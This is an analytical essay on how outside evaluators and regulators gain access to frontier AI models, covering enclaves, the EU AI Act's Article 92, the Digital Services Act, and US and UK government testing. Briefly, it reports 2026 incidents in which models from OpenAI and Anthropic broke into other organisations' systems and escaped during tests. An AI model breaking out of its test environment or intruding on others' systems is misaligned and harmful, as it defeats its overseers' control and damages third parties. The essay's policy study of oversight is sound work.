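An enclave proves which program ran, but somebody still has to choose the program. Some earlier designs require the developer to read and approve the evaluator's code, which reveals the test and lets the developer block tests it doesn't like. Even without this veto, the interface provides only a fixed set of signals. An evaluator who thinks of a new method partway through has to request a new version, and the developer can delay approving it.

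Attestation also doesn't show whether the inputs are complete. *Auditor in a box* suggests using enclaves for repeated checks of a developer's internal practices, which could let an auditor search confidential records without taking them away. But the enclave can search only the records that the company loads into it. If staff discussed a failed safety test only in person, or the company left out the week when its monitoring was down, the signed result would be genuine but misleading. An evaluator would have a better chance of finding these gaps by talking to staff.

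Auditors using an enclave know only that they are testing weights with a certain fingerprint, although McCann-Sayles and Verma write that they know they are testing the correct weights. To show that customers are getting the same model, the developer would need its ordinary servers to produce matching fingerprints. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that does part of this by publishing audit results in a public registry, so that users can check whether they are talking to the audited model. The developer would have to run its whole service in enclaves and update the registry whenever it changed the model. It could still use a different, unaudited model internally.

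Enclaves could give evaluators a little more freedom to publish. If the developer and evaluator write the filter's rules before the test, and the rules always let the overall score out, the developer can't use the filter to block a score it dislikes. This is better than negotiating redactions after the developer has seen the findings. But a contract can still forbid the evaluator from publishing a score that the filter has released, and the developer can refuse to load its next model into the enclave.

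## Access as a legal right

Only a law can make it illegal for a developer to shut out an evaluator, though a private agreement can make doing so embarrassing. If a public body has the legal right to demand access for its own staff or for experts it appoints, the developer can't punish a frank report by withdrawing access. Social media research shows the difference this makes, because researchers had tried working with a company's permission before Europe legislated.

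### Meta's 2020 election study

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta gave outside academics generous terms to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from a New York University research centre, the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the company did not pay the academics. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta gave them almost all the data they asked for.

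But the academics worked through Meta's staff, who handled the raw data and knew how the company's systems fitted together. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the whole project and assessed it in *Science* in 2023. An interview with him, Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, quotes the main points. He thought the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but he said the project was "not a model" for future work because it had "independence by permission from Meta". He also worried that outsiders don't know enough about a company's systems to know what to ask for, and that the company has little reason to tell them.

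A dispute over one of the experiments illustrates the problem. The researchers compared Facebook users who were given a chronological feed with users who kept the normal feed, which an algorithm arranges. The chronological group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which seemed to count in the algorithm's favour. But in early November 2020, during the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed to push down untrustworthy news about the election. The published paper did not report these changes, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out in a later letter to *Science*. They found that the changed algorithm had cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to Courthouse News.

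A change of that size could reverse a result. Suppose the normal feed usually shows each user 100 untrustworthy posts and the chronological feed shows 90. If emergency changes cut the normal feed's number to 76, the chronological feed would appear to increase exposure by 18%, even though it ordinarily reduces exposure by 10%.

Nobody has shown that this happened, or that Meta hid the changes from the academics. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports Meta's statement that it had been transparent with them. The editor of *Science* thought no correction was warranted, but the journal published an editorial so that readers would know about the concerns. Still, the study depended on a feed that Meta could change at any time.

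Meta also didn't have to take part in a second study, and had never promised to. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* notes that there was no such partnership for the 2024 election.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some access that would otherwise depend on a company's permission. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants a platform's internal data applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the final decision. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

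The regulator vets the researchers, so the platform can't pick friendly ones. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds their research, and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern risks that the platform poses to society in the EU, or the measures meant to reduce them.

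Once the regulator has sent its request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. The only grounds are that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative. These grounds are about as narrow as those Meta accepted in 2020, but a regulator now decides whether they apply. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold, which partly answers Wagner's worry that outsiders don't know what to request.

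The largest platforms had to comply with most of the act from August 2023, but researchers could not apply for internal data until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A regulator then has up to 80 working days to decide on an application, so even the first applicants might have waited until late February 2026 for a decision. Researchers studying an election called at short notice would probably not get the data before the vote.

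A quicker route covers data that is already public, which platforms provide through research tools such as Meta's Content Library. But the European Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had set up burdensome procedures that often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Companies can evidently resist a legal right to access too, although this costs them more than refusing a voluntary request.

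Article 40 also gives researchers less than Meta did in one respect. It entitles them to data, but it doesn't let them order a platform to change thousands of people's feeds so they can measure the effect. They still need the company's cooperation for such experiments. This limit matters less for AI, because an overseer with deep access to a model can run experiments on it without involving any of its users.

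### What the Commission can demand from AI developers

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Commission a power of access, which it exercises through its AI Office. The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the act's scientific panel.

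The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. If it then requests access, it must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusing. Article 92 allows access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights, so a developer could have argued for years in court that they were not included.

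*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, removes most of that doubt. The Commission can request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can ask to inspect and modify the system while it is running. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", so the law now contains something close to the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September.

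Several other provisions stop a developer from technically complying while making the work impossible. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, and the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't study the test. Evaluators elsewhere have to rely on a promise or an enclave for this protection. The Commission would still need a way to check that the logging was off.

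These powers are stronger than anything METR or Transluce has obtained by agreement, but Article 92 is about access to models and gives officials no right to sit in a developer's offices or question its engineers in private. The Commission can demand documents under a separate article, but an engineer's doubts about a safety test may not be written down.

The act may also not cover some of the most important models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this could give the Commission full access to a model on sale and none to a stronger one the company already uses internally. The exclusion makes sense for a university's prototype, but much less for a frontier developer, whose riskiest model may be one it hasn't released.

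### Choosing the Commission's experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to conduct an evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint them directly from the scientific panel, which has 60 members according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider ties to every AI provider, not only the one under evaluation. These ties include shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission would therefore have to consider an investment by Anthropic in a firm that evaluates OpenAI, whereas AEF-1 only requires the evaluator to disclose it. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

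A developer may object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that objection only if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. OpenAI, by contrast, approves each Transluce employee who takes part in its pilot.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, criticised the March draft for not requiring experts to declare conflicts of interest in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final text does require this, but the Commission still only has to take an expert's ties into account, and no tie is automatically disqualifying. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, bars experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years.

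Uuk proposes that, until August 2028, people be allowed to come straight from AI developers to evaluate models, because qualified candidates are so scarce. In return, he would ban experts from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after their appointment. It seems right to be stricter about later jobs than earlier ones, but the final rules on experts contain no such ban, so a specialist could evaluate a company's model and join the company a few months later.

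### The first four months

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the AI Office could engage informally with companies before that date and could compel them afterwards. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, says the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

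The AI Office then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

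The Commission may next open a formal investigation of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after gaining the power to demand access to a model, the Commission had not yet used that power on either company over these incidents.

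This looks timid beside the Commission's public statements. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. But under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only when requests for information have fallen short, so it has to send letters first. It could move faster by relying on the other ground for evaluation, systemic risk, which has no such condition.

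The AI Office also prefers to talk. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers "a first tool of choice". This approach is sensible with a company that wants to comply, and cheaper for everyone. Bank supervisors worked with banks in the same way, and some supervisors became reluctant to press a point.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents, because the models escaped during tests and the exclusion for research may apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Stanciuc reports the counter-argument that the incidents may show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, it will have good access to finished products but little legal power over the work where the worst incidents of 2026 occurred.

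The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Some developers might pay that to protect their most valuable secrets, so the threat of losing the European market probably matters more.

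### Government evaluators without legal powers

The British and American governments began testing frontier models before the EU did, by agreement with developers. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no legal power to demand access to a model. At the Bletchley Park summit that month, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet let the institute do so. Access later improved, and the institute has since tested many frontier models.

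Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

Access by agreement has an advantage, because companies may volunteer things that no official would have known to request, such as the list of weaknesses in their safety filters that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes. Testers who can't fine a company may well have franker conversations with its engineers, because a company that expects a fine will have its lawyers read every answer first.

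But these testers face the same problem as METR. A company that dislikes their report can give them the next model later, or for less time, and blame a tight release schedule. The threat is weaker than it would be against a small charity, since AI companies want government contracts and goodwill. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weaker, because they rarely learn what access a government asked for and didn't get.

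### The June 2026 executive order

The United States has since moved towards something between an agreement and a law. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement.

Events that same month showed why a company might hesitate to refuse. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

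If so, the US government has strong leverage over access but has accepted few of the limits that usually come with it. The EU's AI Office must give its reasons for requesting a model, and a company can challenge its decisions in court. American companies have less information about their own government's process. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which tests the government runs, what result would lead it to block a model, or whether it treats all companies alike.

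Thirty days is also short. It contains about 21 business days, roughly the time the EU's code of practice gives as an example for a single evaluation. And "up to" sets only a maximum, so a company could offer a week.

### Amodei's proposals

In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into the company. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his law would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

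Amodei's waiting period would give evaluators time before one of the riskiest internal uses, whereas most schemes, including the June order, concentrate on the weeks before release. It would last about 43 to 64 business days, two to three times as long as the code's example.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Anthropic would benefit from a law that made its rivals do what it already does voluntarily, and a company that helps write the rules may write them to suit itself. But Anthropic would also lose some control over outside checks. In 2026 it was able to drop METR's planned check of its computing power midway through. Evaluators with a legal right to the records could have continued.

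The law would achieve that only if a public body appointed the evaluators, or at least had the final say over removing them. If the law only required developers to have evaluators, each developer could choose a lenient firm, as factories in Gujarat did when the state made audits compulsory.

### Which tests should governments run themselves?

A government with a right of access can send its own staff or appoint private experts. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Merlin Stein and colleagues, examines how regulators make this choice in nine regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It also compares four types of auditor.

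| Auditor | Main incentive | Resources | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Answers to the public | Inflexible | Can build it if the public cares about the risk | Legal mandates and security clearances |
| Private auditor appointed by a public body | Do good work, to be chosen again | Inflexible, because of public tendering | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
| Private auditor chosen by the company | Be lenient, to be chosen again | Flexible | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
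| The company's own team | The company's interests | Available at once | Knows the product | Internal |

Both types of private auditor want to be chosen again, so the table's most useful lesson is that who chooses the auditor matters more than whether the auditor is a public employee. Stein and colleagues stress that these types are idealised and that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for example because they also sell consulting.

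Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves in industries where accidents could badly harm outsiders, where risks were uncertain, where checking a company's claims was costly, and where auditors had to handle sensitive information. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. In a large market with many small firms, speed and cost matter more, and private auditors have the advantage.

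Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests of frontier AI, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, because the field is concentrated and uncertain and involves many secrets. They would leave black-box tests, and audits of a company's governance and security, mostly to private firms under public supervision.

The paper acknowledges that it did not measure how effective each regime was, so its evidence shows what regulators do but not what works. For example, regulators may have taken over nuclear audits for good reasons or because of one famous accident. Some of the paper's measures are also crude, such as using the number of Google News results to estimate how much the public cares about an industry's risks.

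The conclusion conflicts with Brundage and colleagues' preference for private auditors, but the two views are easier to reconcile if the audit work is divided. Stein and colleagues split an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Private specialists could fine-tune a model and report what it could then do, while officials decided whether the risk was acceptable. Article 92 allows this arrangement. The officials would still need to understand the evidence well enough to notice a bad test.

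### Too few people

The EU unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before its new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK institute, which can't compel anyone, says it has more than 100 technical staff. Stein and colleagues estimate very roughly that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of people for audits, as it does for nuclear safety.

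Thirty-six people could still do useful work on a few companies. If 18 of them tested models in teams of six, and each evaluation took three months, they could complete 12 a year. That is two for each of six frontier developers, with as many people on each evaluation as METR has at Anthropic. This would leave no evaluations for the other two dozen companies that received the first requests, and little capacity to check whether the answers to those requests are true. An open letter described in Uuk's newsletter says that the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

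Pay is a harder problem than staff numbers, because an AI company can offer an experienced researcher several times an official's salary, plus shares. Governments can partly compensate with interesting work and unusual access, which seems to have helped the British institute. They could also charge developers a levy, as the US nuclear regulator does with the companies it oversees, and exempt technical staff from normal pay scales. Appointing outside experts for a few months at a time avoids the salary problem, but those experts then return to a job market where the developers are the best employers.

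### Political direction

A legal right of access protects an overseer from the company but not from the government. If a minister can remove an evaluator for an unwelcome report, that evaluator has as much to lose by being frank as one a developer can expel.

Governments also influence which questions their evaluators ask. In February 2025, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later, a new US administration that cared more about standards and international competition removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, but an overseer whose subject changes with the government can't reassure people about the subjects it has dropped.

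The AI Office faces a different pressure because it belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates with Washington over trade and wants American support for global AI rules. A decision to investigate two American companies could become part of those negotiations. There is no evidence that this has delayed the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but critics could plausibly suspect that the negotiations influenced the Commission's decision, whatever it decides, so a separate agency would be more credible.

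Political interference can also make oversight too harsh. An official who wants to punish a company for its politics could demand access repeatedly, or hold up a release over a minor finding. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 may have had a good security justification. Without published criteria, the public can't tell whether a decision was based on safety or a grudge.

The usual remedy is to give the people in charge fixed terms, require them to give reasons for their decisions, and let courts review those decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. These protections did not stop President Trump from dismissing one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, before his term ended.

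### What the public gets to hear

Even with full access, the Commission could tell the public almost nothing, because neither Article 92 nor the articles on evaluations in the implementing rules require it to publish what it finds. Uuk recommended a duty to publish a summary with trade secrets removed, but the final rules on evaluations don't include such a duty. Experts must not disclose confidential information, and those rules give them no right to say they disagree with the Commission's conclusion.

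Secrecy does less harm when the overseer can force a company to act. Suppose a regulator detects 90% of serious problems, publishes none of them, and makes developers fix two-thirds of those it detects. That removes 60% of all serious problems. Suppose an independent evaluator also detects 90% and publishes them all, but publicity gets only half of them fixed. That removes 45%. The regulator protects people better in this example, but because it publishes nothing, outsiders could not check whether it was getting two-thirds of the problems fixed or only one-tenth.

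A published summary of each evaluation would help, especially if it stated what access the Commission requested, whether the developer provided it, and what the developer had to change. Regulators could delay its release by a few months if a flaw still needed fixing. Experts could have the right to attach a short dissent, with only dangerous details and genuine secrets removed.

The EU could go further by adopting a rule for AI modeled on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, its law on social media. Article 40 requires researchers to publish their results, whereas the AI Act's experts work on the Commission's behalf and report to it. Under the new rule, a scientist could apply to study a developer's models or incident records, and the developer would have to provide access once a regulator had vetted the scientist. Models and incident records would be harder to secure than social media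 posts, so the scientist might have to work in a secure enclave or at the developer's site. But neither the developer nor the government would choose the research question, and both would see the results at the same time as the public.
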